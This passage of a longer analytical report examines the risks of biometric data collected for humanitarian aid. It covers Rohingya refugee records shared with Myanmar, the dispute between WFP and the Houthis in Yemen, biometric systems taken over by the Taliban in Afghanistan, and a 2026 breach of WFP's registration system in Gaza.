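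UNHCR said it had carried out several risk assessments before signing the 2018 agreement, but not a "full-fledged" data protection impact assessment. It said it had considered refugees' consent, the format of the data, limits on how the data could be used, and its own written authorisation for disclosures, and had weighed the dangers against the benefits of upholding the right to return. UNHCR's policy required a data protection impact assessment before any transfer arrangement that might harm the protection of refugees' data. A former senior official told Human Rights Watch that the agency generally did not conduct such assessments.

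UNHCR also said that its staff in both countries had monitored the effects of the data sharing and found no harm to refugees or their families. Importantly, Bangladesh had not forced anyone on the lists to return. But UNHCR's finding is hard to accept unless one leaves out harm short of forced return. Twenty-one people had left their shelters in fear, and one of them said that security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if they did not go back. In November 2018, an aid worker saw camp leaders try, and fail, to force families onto buses.

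The two organisations also disagreed about a rule in UNHCR's *Handbook on Voluntary Repatriation*. Under the rule, staff must never link registration, or any other exercise to verify refugees, directly with registration for voluntary return. Otherwise refugees may think they have to sign up to go home to receive aid, and their decision to return may not be voluntary.

UNHCR argued that this rule did not apply, because nobody in 2018 was registering to return. It said Bangladesh was only sending names so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible, and any return would need a separate decision by the refugee. Human Rights Watch replied that the rule exists to prevent coerced consent, and that the same danger arises when someone registering for aid has to decide whether to agree to an eligibility check.

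UNHCR has the better reading of the rule's wording. But the confusion the rule is meant to prevent did occur, at least for the man who thought he would lose his card if he refused. Telling people at the same desk that they were free to refuse did not prevent it in his case, so the agency would have needed another way to do so.

### What went wrong

Staff combined two purposes in one interview and did not explain the risks, and UNHCR gave the data to a government that could pass them on. Correcting any one of these failures would not have fixed the other two.

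Combining the two purposes was the easiest problem to avoid. Staff could have issued the Smart Card first and asked on another day about sharing data with Myanmar. Human Rights Watch recommended separating the two exercises and keeping a strict firewall between their databases. This would have taken more time and money in camps that held hundreds of thousands of people, but the answers were not urgent, because UNHCR did not consider returns safe.

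A separate interview would not have helped much if staff had still said nothing about the dangers. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not warned refugees of particular risks before taking their details. They could have told refugees that Bangladesh had forced Rohingya back to Myanmar in 1978 and again between 1992 and 1997, and that UNHCR had tacitly condoned it. They could also have explained that returnees would pass through reception centres surrounded by barbed wire and would have to register for National Verification Cards, which identify Rohingya as non-citizens.

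UNHCR's public statements made matters worse. When registration began, a spokesman told the reporter Schlein that it would help preserve refugees' right to return home voluntarily. In September 2018 another official said on a Rohingya radio programme that the Smart Card was not associated with repatriation. The official did mention that Bangladesh would share some limited information about people and their villages with Myanmar, but not that this would include photographs and thumbprints or be used to assess who could return. In November, after refugees protested, an official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said that Reuters had quoted this selectively and that staff had meant only that sharing data would not trigger returns, a distinction few refugees could have been expected to draw.

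A refugee could say no to UNHCR, but once the data had been passed to Bangladesh, its government controlled whether her name stayed off the lists. Even a perfect interview could not have solved this problem. Refusing seems to have made little difference. Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names, and UNHCR counted some 880,000 Rohingya refugees in the country in June 2021. The two figures do not cover exactly the same people, since the population had changed and the earlier lists drew on the government's own data. But if they are roughly comparable, either almost every family agreed or many who refused were listed anyway.

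Even refugees who agreed to share their data could not control who later held it. In February 2021 Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government. The generals whose troops had driven the refugees out now held the details of people who, in 2018, had been willing to let a civilian government check their addresses. One refugee told Human Rights Watch that he was especially worried about this. UNHCR could stop sharing new records with Bangladesh, but it could not retrieve the ones already in Myanmar.

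### Myanmar's checks since 2025

Myanmar is still checking the lists. BSS reported that in April 2025 the military government told Bangladesh it had identified 180,000 people as eligible to return and was still examining the photographs and names of another 70,000. *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (ABC News, August 2026) gives newer figures from Myanmar's foreign ministry.

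| Date | Names on the lists | People Myanmar had confirmed | Share of the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | At least 830,000 | About 42,000 | 5% |
| April 2025 | About 800,000 | 180,000 | 23% |
| End of July 2026 | 828,824 | 308,797 | 37% |

By the end of July 2026 Myanmar had checked 426,545 names, just over half the total. It confirmed 308,797 people as former residents of Rakhine, said it could not verify 113,507, and accused 4,241 of involvement in terrorism.

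These figures give some support to UNHCR's argument about the right to return. A government that calls the Rohingya "Bengalis" and treats them as illegal settlers has now acknowledged that more than 300,000 of them used to live in Rakhine, though that is not the same as recognising them as citizens. It has also failed to verify more than a quarter of the people it checked, and that decision may count against any of them who try to go home.

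The accusations of terrorism are more worrying. Human Rights Watch had already interviewed a man who was on a Myanmar list of suspected members of a Rohingya armed group but had also been cleared for return. He feared that the clearance was a trap to arrest him. Myanmar has now made similar accusations against thousands of people on Bangladesh's lists. It has biometric data that could help it recognise them if they return, whether or not the accusations are true.

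Returns may also be closer than they were. On November 19, 2026, the International Court of Justice, which had found Myanmar responsible for genocide, ordered it to "facilitate the safe and dignified return" of Rohingya displaced by its wrongful acts (Reuters, 2026, *World Court says Myanmar must allow safe return of Rohingya refugees*). A day later, Bangla Mirror's *Dhaka eyes Rohingya repatriation within 18 months* (2026) quoted Bangladesh's state minister for foreign affairs, Humaiun Kobir, as hoping to arrange safe passage within 12 to 18 months if safeguards were in place in Rakhine.

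Expecting returns may be optimistic. Myanmar says it will take refugees back only when Rakhine is more secure, and the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group fighting the military, controls much of the state. If returns do begin, the registration data could help families prove where they lived, but it could also help officials pressure particular families to leave.

### Wider access inside Bangladesh

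Human Rights Watch had recommended limiting which Bangladeshi authorities could see the data, but UNHCR expected to introduce an arrangement in 2026 that would give more of them access. According to UNHCR's *Privacy Notice*, seven government bodies will be able to look up refugees through a database built by the Bangladesh Computer Council. They include the home and foreign ministries, the passport department, the telecommunications regulator and the Election Commission. UNHCR says the seven bodies will get no new categories of data and that the change should make it easier for refugees to obtain services such as legal SIM cards.

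The Election Commission wants the data so it can keep refugees off the voter roll. In March 2025 one of its officials announced that UNHCR had agreed to share its biometric database, according to DigiBanglaTech's *UNHCR Grants Election Commission Access to Rohingya Biometric Database*. Rohingya leaders objected at once, as Rohingya Khobor reported in *Rohingya reject UNHCR Bangladesh biometric data agreement fear persecution* (2025). By August the commission still had no access, and its officials complained that they could not run the fingerprints through their own matching system (*EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'*, 2025).

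In June 2026 the commission asked instead for a connection that would let it query UNHCR's records without holding a copy, according to Risingbd's *রোহিঙ্গা তথ্য যাচাইয়ে ‘ডাটাবেজ নয়, এপিআই’ চায় ইসি*. The earlier plan had stalled over which part of the government would control the data. A query system is an improvement because UNHCR could log each search and cut off access if the commission misused it, but officials could still decide who may vote using fingerprints that people gave to get food.

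Refugees will have little say in this. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* tells them that the new arrangement will cover their data without any action on their part. It also warns that refusing to let the agency and government process their data may lead to deregistration and the loss of protection and assistance. In 2021 UNHCR had stressed that people could refuse to share data with Myanmar and keep their aid. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one covered only refusals to share data with Myanmar.

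In May 2023 UNHCR ordered hundreds of refugees in the Nayapara and Kutupalong camps to renew their face, iris and fingerprint records, and warned that those who did not would lose access to humanitarian supplies. Two years later 400 families were off the food aid list, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. The outlet thought the dispute reflected the difficulty of delivering aid on a huge scale more than wrongdoing by anyone.

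UNHCR has tightened its stated requirements for sending data to Myanmar. It now says the new arrangement is not meant for such sharing unless the agency considers conditions suitable for return and the refugee has made an informed decision to go back. In 2018, Bangladesh could send the data long before anyone had decided to return. The new requirements would largely correct that if Bangladesh followed them.

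Recent arrivals have the most to gain. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026) records that UNHCR and the government took biometric data from about 140,000 new arrivals in 2025 and gave their households cards for food and cooking gas. Most of them probably reached Bangladesh after it had sent its lists to Myanmar, so Myanmar may not yet have their records. UNHCR says Bangladesh has assured it that it will not share data with Myanmar or other third parties. But UNHCR also recorded 4,808 people whom Bangladesh turned away or sent back at the border in 2025, and it secured the release of only 183 people in 871 attempts to help those at risk. Given how little influence it had at the border, UNHCR may struggle to hold Bangladesh to its assurance about the data.

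## Yemen: biometric registration as a condition of food aid

In Yemen, WFP and the authorities were publicly arguing over who would hold recipients' biometrics before most people had enrolled, whereas refugees in Bangladesh discovered after enrolling that Myanmar had their records. In 2019 the dispute in Yemen stopped general food aid to 850,000 people in the capital, Sana'a, for about two months.

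Civil war has divided Yemen since 2015. The Houthis, an armed movement allied with Iran, control Sana'a and most of the north, where most Yemenis live. The internationally recognised government, backed by a Saudi-led coalition, controls much of the south. The World Food Programme (WFP) worked in both areas, and in 2018 it was trying to feed 10 million people a month.

### How food went missing

Reports of aid food on sale in Sana'a led WFP to survey people on its lists in 2018. In December, WFP announced that many of them had not been receiving their rations and that at least one local partner had committed fraud. The partner was affiliated with the Houthi-run education ministry, according to UN News' *‘Stealing’ food from hungry Yemenis ‘must stop immediately’, says UN agency*. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that WFP also had photographs of trucks illicitly removing food from distribution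 centres and had found local officials falsifying records and manipulating the choice of recipients. A senior Houthi official replied that WFP had no proof and said he would welcome an independent investigation.

Michael (2018), in *AP Investigation*, used documents and more than 70 interviews to show that theft was common on both sides of the war. In government-held Taiz, 705 food baskets disappeared from a warehouse. An aid official accused an army unit of taking them, but its commander said recipients had taken them because they were tired of waiting. In the north, the education ministry handled half of WFP's food baskets. A former acting minister who had defected from the Houthis said at least 15,000 baskets a month in Sana'a went to the black market or to fighters. A Houthi-controlled newspaper discovered that hundreds of its staff had been on the ministry's recipient lists for more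 than a year, although few had received any food.

WFP estimated that seven centres in Sana'a had lost about 1,200 tonnes of food over two months. Its spokesman said 600 tonnes was only about 1 percent of the food, according to The National's *UN food agency accuses Houthis of diverting relief supplies*. But WFP could monitor only 20 percent of deliveries, and it admitted in UN News' *The ‘abuse of food relief in Yemen’ must end now* (2019) that no one could say how widespread the problem was. The total loss is unknown and could have been much larger than 1 percent.

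### From demand to suspension

WFP had been negotiating with the Houthis over biometrics since December 2017, according to Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen*. The fraud gave WFP a stronger reason to insist on them. It refused to introduce cash payments in Houthi areas unless it could use a system with iris scans and ten fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *World Food Program calls for biometric system to reduce theft*.

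The two sides signed a concept note on biometrics in January 2019, but the Houthis objected to the plan in April, according to slides that WFP (2019) showed its board. Sources told Reuters that Houthi leaders had asked WFP to stop registering people after realising the system bypassed Sana'a's supervision.

In Reuters' *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (2019), the Houthi leader Mohammed Ali al-Houthi said that WFP was breaking Yemeni law by insisting on control of the data. The Houthis wanted the Social Welfare Fund, an agency based in Sana'a, to run the registration. Al-Houthi said they had also proposed cards for recipients and cash instead of food, but WFP had refused. He distrusted WFP because it took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which led the coalition fighting the Houthis. WFP said its funding did not affect its independence.

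The Houthis also alleged that WFP could be a front for intelligence work. *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* (Clausen and Martins, 2021) says that WFP's partnership with the data analysis company Palantir made this more believable, but gives no evidence that WFP passed Yemeni records to anyone. Still, the worry was not absurd, because a list of who lives where in enemy territory would be useful to any army. The Houthis' proposal also had an obvious flaw, since it would have given the register to the same authorities whose education ministry was linked to the fraud.

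In May 2019 WFP threatened a phased suspension, according to Biometric Update's *Some Yemeni rebel leaders block biometric registration*. On June 20, WFP stopped general food distributions in Sana'a city but kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* required an agreement on an independent exercise to identify recipients and on introducing biometric registration before distributions could resume.

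The Houthis signed an agreement on August 3, and technical annexes followed within days. WFP was to register 9 million people in Houthi areas and give them smartcards. It promised to restart deliveries in Sana'a before registration began, according to UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019). Resuming aid first was humane, but it removed the Houthis' most urgent reason to carry out the agreement.

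WFP scheduled a pilot for November but postponed it because talks over the details were dragging on. By February 2020 registration had not begun in Houthi areas, and a Houthi official was still calling WFP's demand for control of the data illegal, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*.

### Who was under pressure

The suspension put pressure on the Houthi authorities by withholding food from people who had no part in the decision. A woman in Sana'a went hungry because two organisations disagreed about a database. She could not get her ration back by offering her fingerprints, because nobody there was collecting them.

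People who must enrol to eat are under pressure to register. WFP described giving biometrics as voluntary. Critics doubted that people who needed the food could freely consent, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's summary of Clausen's policy brief *Piloting Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* (2021). The brief also mentions reports of recipients who feared how others might use their data, according to Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid*.

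WFP wanted the Houthi authorities' permission to register people, and the Houthis wanted control over the resulting data. Neither side based its position on recipients' consent, so letting people decline a scan and still eat would not have settled the dispute. Anyone who later holds these records should therefore not treat the 2019 agreement as evidence that the people in them consented.

In an internal audit, WFP (2020) found that it was registering close to half of its recipients in the south without biometrics because they were under 18. This shows that WFP could run a large distribution in which many people had no biometric record. It is not evidence that an adult could refuse, because the exemption depended on age.

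### Whether stopping the food was justified

WFP's best argument was that failing to act on diversion also left people hungry. David Beasley, its director, called diversion "the stealing of food from the mouths of hungry people". PRIO's *Piloting Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* reports that donors were also pressing agencies to adopt biometrics. If donors had lost confidence and stopped paying, recipients could have lost far more than two months of food.

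Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development told Devex that if no aid would get through without such a system, the right thing was to provide none. But he thought the choice was much harder if half the aid was getting through, because stopping deliveries would take food from the people who were receiving it.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the scale of the theft. Suppose a share *p* of the food reaches the right people without biometrics, and a larger share *q* would reach them with biometrics. A suspension of *m* months costs those people *mp* months of food. Once registration is working, they gain *q* − *p* months of food every month. They break even after this many months:

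$$\frac{mp}{q-p}$$

For a two-month suspension, that takes four months if biometrics raise the share from 50 to 75 percent, but three years if they raise it from 90 to 95 percent. The formula understates the harm because a starving child cannot make up for missed meals later, though it may also overstate it because WFP could send the undelivered food elsewhere. It also applies only if registration follows the suspension, which mostly did not happen in the north.

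Critics doubted that biometrics addressed the main problem. Sikandra Kurdi of the International Food Policy Research Institute saw a good case for biometric identity cards in a country where many people had no identity papers, but told Devex that aid fell short mainly because of politics. In *Biometric Technology in Yemen*, Cherry (2020) argued that agencies should put access to aid ahead of technology that might not suit the country. WFP was right to act against the theft, but it had a weaker case for making biometrics the condition for food aid, especially as it later accepted a registration without them.

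In December 2023, WFP suspended general food aid to 9.5 million people in northern Yemen because it was short of money and could not agree with the Houthi authorities on updating old recipient lists. According to a WFP audit (2025), the Houthis refused biometric registration but accepted a pilot registration in three districts based on names and household details. WFP judged the pilot a success and resumed emergency food aid in August 2024.

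Independent evaluators found that the pause had made severe food deprivation worse (WFP). They also found that WFP had not fully analysed how cutting the number of recipients would affect communities. Lack of money was a large part of the reason for the pause, so the dispute over registration does not account for all of it.

### The shared server room

The 2019 agreement was meant to settle who would control the data by keeping them in Yemen. Registration devices would stay offline, and a joint server room would hold the biometrics. WFP's auditors said this meant the authorities would in practice perform some key controls, with technical support from WFP. In November 2019 WFP was still developing or testing some of the protections.

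This arrangement made it harder to send records abroad without the Houthis' knowledge, which answered their main complaint. It did much less to protect recipients from the Houthis. An armed group that controls the building can take the server, and encryption helps only if the group cannot get the keys. Keeping the data outside Yemen would have reduced that danger, but the data could still have leaked, as WFP's later breach in Gaza showed.

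Offline devices also make deduplication harder. A device without a connection can compare a new recipient only with the records it carries, so a wider check must wait until staff load the new records onto the server. WFP later kept separate SCOPE systems for the two parts of the country, which would make it harder to notice someone enrolled in both. Newer designs can detect double claims without a central biometric database, but the 2019 agreement did not use such a design.

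WFP eventually tested the joint data centre and registered the biometrics of about 60,000 people in a northern pilot in June 2021, according to an audit by WFP (2022). A year later it had still not carried out a privacy impact assessment (its version of a data protection impact assessment) for the north. It completed one in 2023, but used data from 2018, set no clear timeline for reducing the risks and made nobody responsible for doing so.

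### Whether biometrics would have stopped the theft

Biometric checks work best for catching people who enrol twice or collect someone else's ration, but most of the theft that investigators described in 2018 involved neither.

| What investigators found | Whether a biometric check would stop it |
|---|---|
| Trucks removing food from distribution centres | No, because the food is gone before anyone scans a finger |
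| Listed people who never received food | Often, because a thief could not collect in their names without their fingers or eyes |
| Officials favouring supporters and soldiers' families | No, because these are real people with their own fingerprints |
| Recipients getting less than a full ration | No, because a scan records a visit and not the weight of the sack |

Biometric records could still help expose theft from trucks. If a centre receives 1,000 rations and scans only 700 people, someone should ask what happened to the other 300 rations. Any other reliable receipt would show the same gap, though staff could forge paper signatures more easily than scans. Corrupt staff could also scan a recipient and hand over only half a ration, so WFP would still need to ask people what they received.

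Registration could reduce manipulation of recipient lists if WFP chose the recipients itself. That benefit comes from taking control of the lists away from local officials rather than from collecting fingerprints. The 2024 pilot kept part of the benefit by registering people under agreed criteria without biometrics.

WFP had other remedies that were better suited to the theft. By late 2019 it had reduced the education ministry's share of distributions in several northern provinces. It also set up warehouses as checkpoints between the ports and the distribution sites. But in 2021 half of its food, 537,000 tonnes, bypassed these warehouses, largely because supplies arrived late and people needed the food at once. WFP had also stopped monitoring markets for its food, although its auditors considered such monitoring useful. Partners and outside monitors were still reporting alleged diversion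 along the supply chain that year.

By the October 2022 audit, WFP had biometrically registered 2.3 million of an estimated 13 million recipients, or 18 percent, mainly in the south. Elsewhere it compared names on spreadsheets within each province, so it could miss someone listed in two provinces. The auditors called biometric registration key to reducing fraud, but they did not report that diversion had fallen where people had enrolled. WFP's findings on registration in 2020 and 2025 contain no such measurement either.

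The closest thing to a result is a count of 55,035 duplicate biometric records at WFP's office in Aden, in the south, in early 2025, about 5 percent of the total. Staff had not yet resolved them, so, like the duplicates in Ethiopia, they are not a reliable measure of fraud. Even if all were fraudulent, finding them would save no food until someone removed the extra entries. The same audit found more than 5 million active recipients in the southern database, although WFP had registered only 3 million people there for general food aid.

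A better test would compare similar districts before and after biometric registration, using data from deliveries, scans and calls to recipients. WFP made 272,000 calls in 2021 to check that people were receiving their aid, so it could have attempted this. It is plausible that biometrics substantially reduced double claims in Yemen, but their effect on other kinds of diversion will remain largely untested until someone makes this comparison.

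### Raids and withdrawal from the north

The Houthis detained seven WFP employees in January 2025, and one died in custody the next month. In March security forces seized a WFP warehouse, according to WFP's *Yemen Annual Country Report 2025*. On August 31 they raided the agency's offices in the north, including its headquarters in Sana'a. WFP suspended all its work in Houthi areas in September.

The Houthis also took equipment that could hold data. The Cairo Institute for Human Rights Studies reported that they confiscated laptops and servers from the buildings of WFP and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, in the August raid (CIHRS). The German broadcaster DW reported that they took data storage devices. In October a UN official said the Houthis had seized phones, servers and computers from a UN compound, according to The Media Line's *Houthis Detain Dozens of UN Staff in Sana’a*. On January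 29, 2026, they entered at least six empty UN offices and removed most of the telecommunications equipment, according to UN Yemen (2026).

No source shows that the seized equipment held recipients' biometrics. The biometrics most obviously at risk are those of the 60,000 people in the 2021 pilot, but it is unclear whether WFP still held them in 2025, or where. If they were in the joint server room, the Houthis may have been able to reach them without a raid. WFP had collected most of its Yemen biometrics in the south and kept those in a separate system.

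Ordinary lists of recipients are more likely to be lost or stolen than biometric records. In 2024 WFP used spreadsheets to manage aid to about 3 million people across Yemen, and staff could easily have kept these on laptops. A stolen spreadsheet could show who had received aid and where they lived, even though it would not let anyone match a fingerprint.

In January 2026 WFP decided to end the contracts of all 365 of its staff in Houthi areas from the end of March. A UN official blamed the detentions and a lack of money, according to AFP's *World Food Programme terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* (2026). The plan to register 9 million people there had not gone beyond the pilot.

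### Registration in government-held areas

The internationally recognised government, like the Houthis, obstructed biometric registration. In December 2021 it told local authorities to stop permitting registration, and WFP had to pause with 1.1 million people still to enrol. WFP later resumed in the provinces that allowed it. By 2024, 58 percent of the 1.8 million people who received food or cash with a SCOPE card had given biometrics, and WFP had registered the rest by name and other personal details.

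WFP finished updating the records of 3.6 million recipients in the south in April 2024. It then tried to reduce the number to 2.5 million so that scarce food would go to the people who needed it most, but protests and security problems left 3.4 million on the lists. The exercise also wrongly included many people and wrongly excluded many others. Biometrics could not have prevented those mistakes, because a fingerprint can identify a person but can't measure how much they need food. WFP ended general food distributions in the south in December 2025 and prepared a more narrowly targeted emergency programme.

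In September 2026 the Houthis seized the Red Sea coast, and more than 120,000 people fled their homes (Slodkowski 2026, *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate*). WFP expanded emergency aid in Taiz, Aden and Lahj (WFP, *World Food Programme Scales Up Food Assistance as Displacement and Hunger Rise*). Some people in the captured districts may have enrolled while the government was in control and now live under the Houthis. When they gave their fingerprints, they could not have known which side would later control their district.

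## Afghanistan and Gaza: records that fell into other hands

When the Taliban took Kabul on August 15, 2021, they took over much of the equipment that the Afghan state and its foreign backers had used to identify people. Most of these systems served the US military, handled pay for soldiers and officials, or issued identity papers, rather than registering aid recipients. UN agencies had also collected biometrics on Afghans, but the reports of lost data concern military and government systems.

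Those systems are still relevant because many Afghans had to enrol to get something they needed. The army and police used biometrics to vet recruits, and US forces enrolled people who applied to work on their bases. *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* (Bajak, 2021) reports that Afghans also had to give a scan to obtain a passport or driving licence, or to sit an entrance exam for university or the civil service. A police recruit could look for other work, but someone who needed to leave the country could get a passport only from the state, which put them in a position closer to that of a refugee who needs a ration.

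The table combines figures from Bajak and from Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) with Biometric Update's lower estimate for the payroll.

| System | Who built it or paid for it | Size | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIIDE handheld scanners | US military | At least several thousand profiles on each device | The Taliban seized some |
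| ABIS, the Pentagon's central database | US Defense Department, with Northrop Grumman and later Leidos | At least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Unclear how much the seized scanners exposed |
| AABIS, the Afghan police and army database | Afghan government, with FBI support | 8.5 million records | Wiped, according to a Pentagon engineer |
| APPS, the police and army payroll | US Defense Department, with the Afghan company Netlinks | About 500,000 to more than 700,000 people | Accounts conflict |
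| State identity data, including the e-Tazkira card | Afghan government, with Grand Technology Resources and foreign donors | About 9 million people | Apparently in Taliban hands |
| Civil service register | Afghan government | 420,000 employees | The Taliban inherited it |
| Voter rolls | Afghan election authorities, with a German technology company | More than 8 million people | Unclear |

### Captured scanners

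US troops used a portable device called HIIDE (Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment) to scan people's irises, fingerprints and faces and look them up. Two days after Kabul fell, The Intercept (2021) reported that the Taliban had seized some of these devices during their offensive. Its sources were an official at the US Joint Special Operations Command and three former military personnel.

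Data from the devices went into ABIS, which the Pentagon created in 2004 to store biometrics from Afghanistan and Iraq. It was meant for people who might pose a security risk, but it also held records of people who had applied for jobs on US bases or worked on US-funded projects. The journalist Annie Jacobsen has written that the Pentagon aimed to enrol 80 percent of the Afghan population. A US military guide told commanders to enrol "every person who lives within an operational area", with a face photograph, iris scans and all ten fingerprints.

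How much a captured scanner reveals depends on what it stores. The digital rights group EFF notes that some sources thought the devices would have limited use to the Taliban because the data was on remote servers. Two members of the US military told Human Rights Watch that the older model kept much of its data on an internal drive. The newer one stored less, but it still held profiles of local people who worked on US projects, including which US agency they worked for.

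Both accounts could be right. A scanner cut off from ABIS can't search its millions of records, but it can search the few thousand stored on the device, which include the people the Taliban most wanted to find. A former special operations soldier told The Intercept that the Taliban might lack the tools to process the data, but that Pakistan's intelligence service had them.

A device holding 5,000 profiles would cover only 0.2 percent of the 2.5 million Afghans in ABIS, so most of them would not be on it. The risk would be much higher for someone who had worked on a US project in the area where the device was used.

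People who had never enrolled would be in some danger too. If fighters scanned 10,000 of them with this device, at one false match per million comparisons, they would get about 50 false matches. Comparing both irises should greatly reduce that number, but one false match at a Taliban checkpoint could get someone killed.

### The wiped database and the payroll

The Afghan government established AABIS, modeled on ABIS, in late 2009 to keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police. It later grew to include civilians and opponents of the government. William Graves, chief engineer at the Pentagon's biometrics project office, told the Associated Press (AP) that military-grade software had wiped the entire database before the US withdrawal.

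Graves's account is consistent with the reports of seized scanners, because AABIS was a central Afghan database and the scanners were American devices with their own storage. Graves was well placed to know, though his office had an obvious interest in saying that the data were safe. Seven months after the takeover, Human Rights Watch still could not establish whether the Taliban had access to AABIS. Wiping a central database also doesn't erase copies already made. But if Graves was right, the wipe kept the largest collection of Afghan police and army biometrics from the Taliban.

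The payroll system, APPS, was designed to stop fraud, much as aid agencies use biometrics to stop double claims. Each profile had at least 40 fields, including an ID number that linked it to a biometric profile. Biometric Update, summarising an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports about half a million records, covering every member of the army and police. A senior official of the fallen government told AP that there were more than 700,000 records, going back 40 years. The higher figure may include more people who had already left the forces.

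The profiles also described people who had never joined. Each one named the recruit's relatives and two witnesses who had vouched for him, and gave the witnesses' addresses, jobs and family ties. Half a million recruits would mean up to a million witness entries, although the same village elder could easily appear in many of them. A recruit might have agreed to put his own details in the system, but he could not consent for his relatives or witnesses.

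Two contractors who worked on APPS said the fingerprints, iris scans and face scans were in a separate database. This was probably AABIS, which Human Rights Watch says became part of the payroll system in early 2021. If AABIS was wiped, anyone who took APPS could not have used it to identify a man by his fingerprint, but could still have looked up his address and his brothers.

Accounts conflict over what happened to APPS. An employee of the UN Development Programme (UNDP) told Human Rights Watch that the data belonged to the Afghan government, so the Taliban had "unfettered access" as the new government. An unnamed former official also told a journalist that the Taliban could get into the system. But a former government adviser said that technology officers at both ministries and a senior employee of Netlinks had told him that staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed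 the US government had taken the servers out of the country.

Other evidence suggests that the Taliban at least had difficulty using what they found. A contractor who had helped develop the payroll database told AP that he and his colleagues received calls summoning them to the Defence Ministry. A person familiar with one of the systems, which Human Rights Watch did not identify, said the Taliban had detained two senior employees of the company that maintained it to force the company to keep it running, and that the company refused. The Taliban would have had less reason to do this if they could run the system themselves.

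The former intelligence agency, the National Directorate of Security, had its own payroll system in Kabul. A former official said the Taliban had seized equipment the agency left behind and now had "everything", but Human Rights Watch could not verify this. A former security official told AP that the agency's 20 years of intercepted communications had been wiped.

### Identity cards and voter rolls

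The state's identity records were the ones most likely to include ordinary Afghans. In 2010 the government began a campaign to issue an electronic identity card, the e-Tazkira, with money from donors including the United States, the European Union and the World Bank. The system recorded irises, fingerprints and a photograph, along with each person's profession, religion, ethnicity and tribal links. Opponents feared the card would make minorities easier to target, and disputes over whether to include ethnicity and religion delayed it for most of a decade.

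Aid organisations praised the identity data for helping women register land and obtain bank loans. But a technical review that President Ashraf Ghani ordered in 2015 found problems with data security and possible data loss. Staff in each of seven regional offices could see only their own region's records, while authorised staff in Kabul could see all of them. This limited what a corrupt local official could do, but it did not protect the records from a force that captured Kabul.

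Some Afghans tried to protect themselves by giving false answers. A former deputy commander listed his profession as farmer because he had known for years that the Taliban might get the records. Five of the six judges whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had also hidden their profession. These answers might have kept them off a printed list of judges, but their fingerprints could still match a record in another database. Anyone who later uses the data also cannot assume the profession field is accurate, because the people with the most to fear had the strongest reason to lie.

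What happened to the voter rolls is less clear. Officials printed them in full for the 2019 presidential election, so a copy could have survived even if someone wiped the database. The German company that supplied the technology kept the biometric records it had used to check voters that year. But 5,000 handheld devices used to verify voters had disappeared after the 2018 parliamentary elections, and nobody had explained where they went.

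### Evidence that the Taliban used biometrics

Days after Kabul fell, the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute in Washington, predicted that biometric data collected by the US would aid the persecution of thousands of Afghans. To find out whether anything like this had happened, Human Rights Watch interviewed 12 Afghans with expert knowledge of the biometric systems, five foreign researchers, three UN employees and two US military officers.

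The best evidence came from a former military commander, who said Taliban fighters detained him for 12 days in November 2021, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. He recognised the device as a HIIDE from his time in US training programmes. They told him they would kill him if the check confirmed that he had been in the military. It found no match, and they released him.

If his account is accurate, the Taliban had a working scanner and used it to look for former soldiers. The account is also weak evidence that they could not search AABIS or APPS, because a complete database of army biometrics should have included a commander. He might never have enrolled, or the device might have failed to recognise him, but it seems more likely that the scanner was searching only the profiles stored on it.

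The judges' accounts are harder to assess. One woman had fled before the Taliban came to her home, and they then went to her mother's house. She believed that only the Supreme Court's payroll system linked her to that address. She may have been right, but a neighbour or former colleague could also have given them the address, and they would not have needed biometric data to find the house.

In another case, Taliban officials arrested a judge in Bamiyan who was trying to renew his passport. Members of a Telegram group for judges said his fingerprints had helped to identify him. This is the only case in Human Rights Watch's findings where a biometric match reportedly led to an arrest. Human Rights Watch learned of it second-hand, from a screenshot of the group.

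A Taliban commander, Nawazuddin Haqqani, reportedly told the news outlet Zenger News in August 2021 that his unit was using US-made scanners to search Interior Ministry and other national databases. He said the unit was gathering information on journalists and human rights workers. This may have been true, but he had a reason to make his enemies think they could not hide.

Journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were stopping buses, using biometric scanners to pick out members of the security forces, and executing them. The source of the fighters' data is unclear. By 2021, everyone still funding or expanding biometric systems in Afghanistan had had at least four years' warning of how an enemy might use them.

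None of this shows how much biometrics contributed to the killings after the takeover. Human Rights Watch documented 47 former members of the security forces whom the Taliban killed or forcibly disappeared between August 15 and October 31, 2021. The detained commander had also seen fighters at checkpoints comparing people with lists of names and photographs, which can be done without a scanner. In some places, ordinary personnel files were probably more dangerous than biometric data.

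Human Rights Watch wrote to the US government, the European Union, the World Bank, the UN's migration agency and three companies, asking how they had protected the data and whether they had warned the people affected. Only one company replied, and it did not want its answer published. Human Rights Watch also urged UNHCR and countries that assess Afghan asylum claims to take the Taliban's control of these systems into account. Doing so would help applicants who had no particular reason to fear the Taliban until the Taliban acquired records of where they had worked.

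### The breach in Gaza

In Gaza, the aid agency kept its records, but on May 14, 2026, intruders broke into WFP's self-registration application, an online system through which people register for food and cash. Goldberg and Loy reported in The New Humanitarian that the breach exposed information about some 600,000 households, including names, ID numbers, mobile numbers and locations. The records were not reported to be biometric, and WFP said the breach did not affect SCOPE, the system in which it can store fingerprints.

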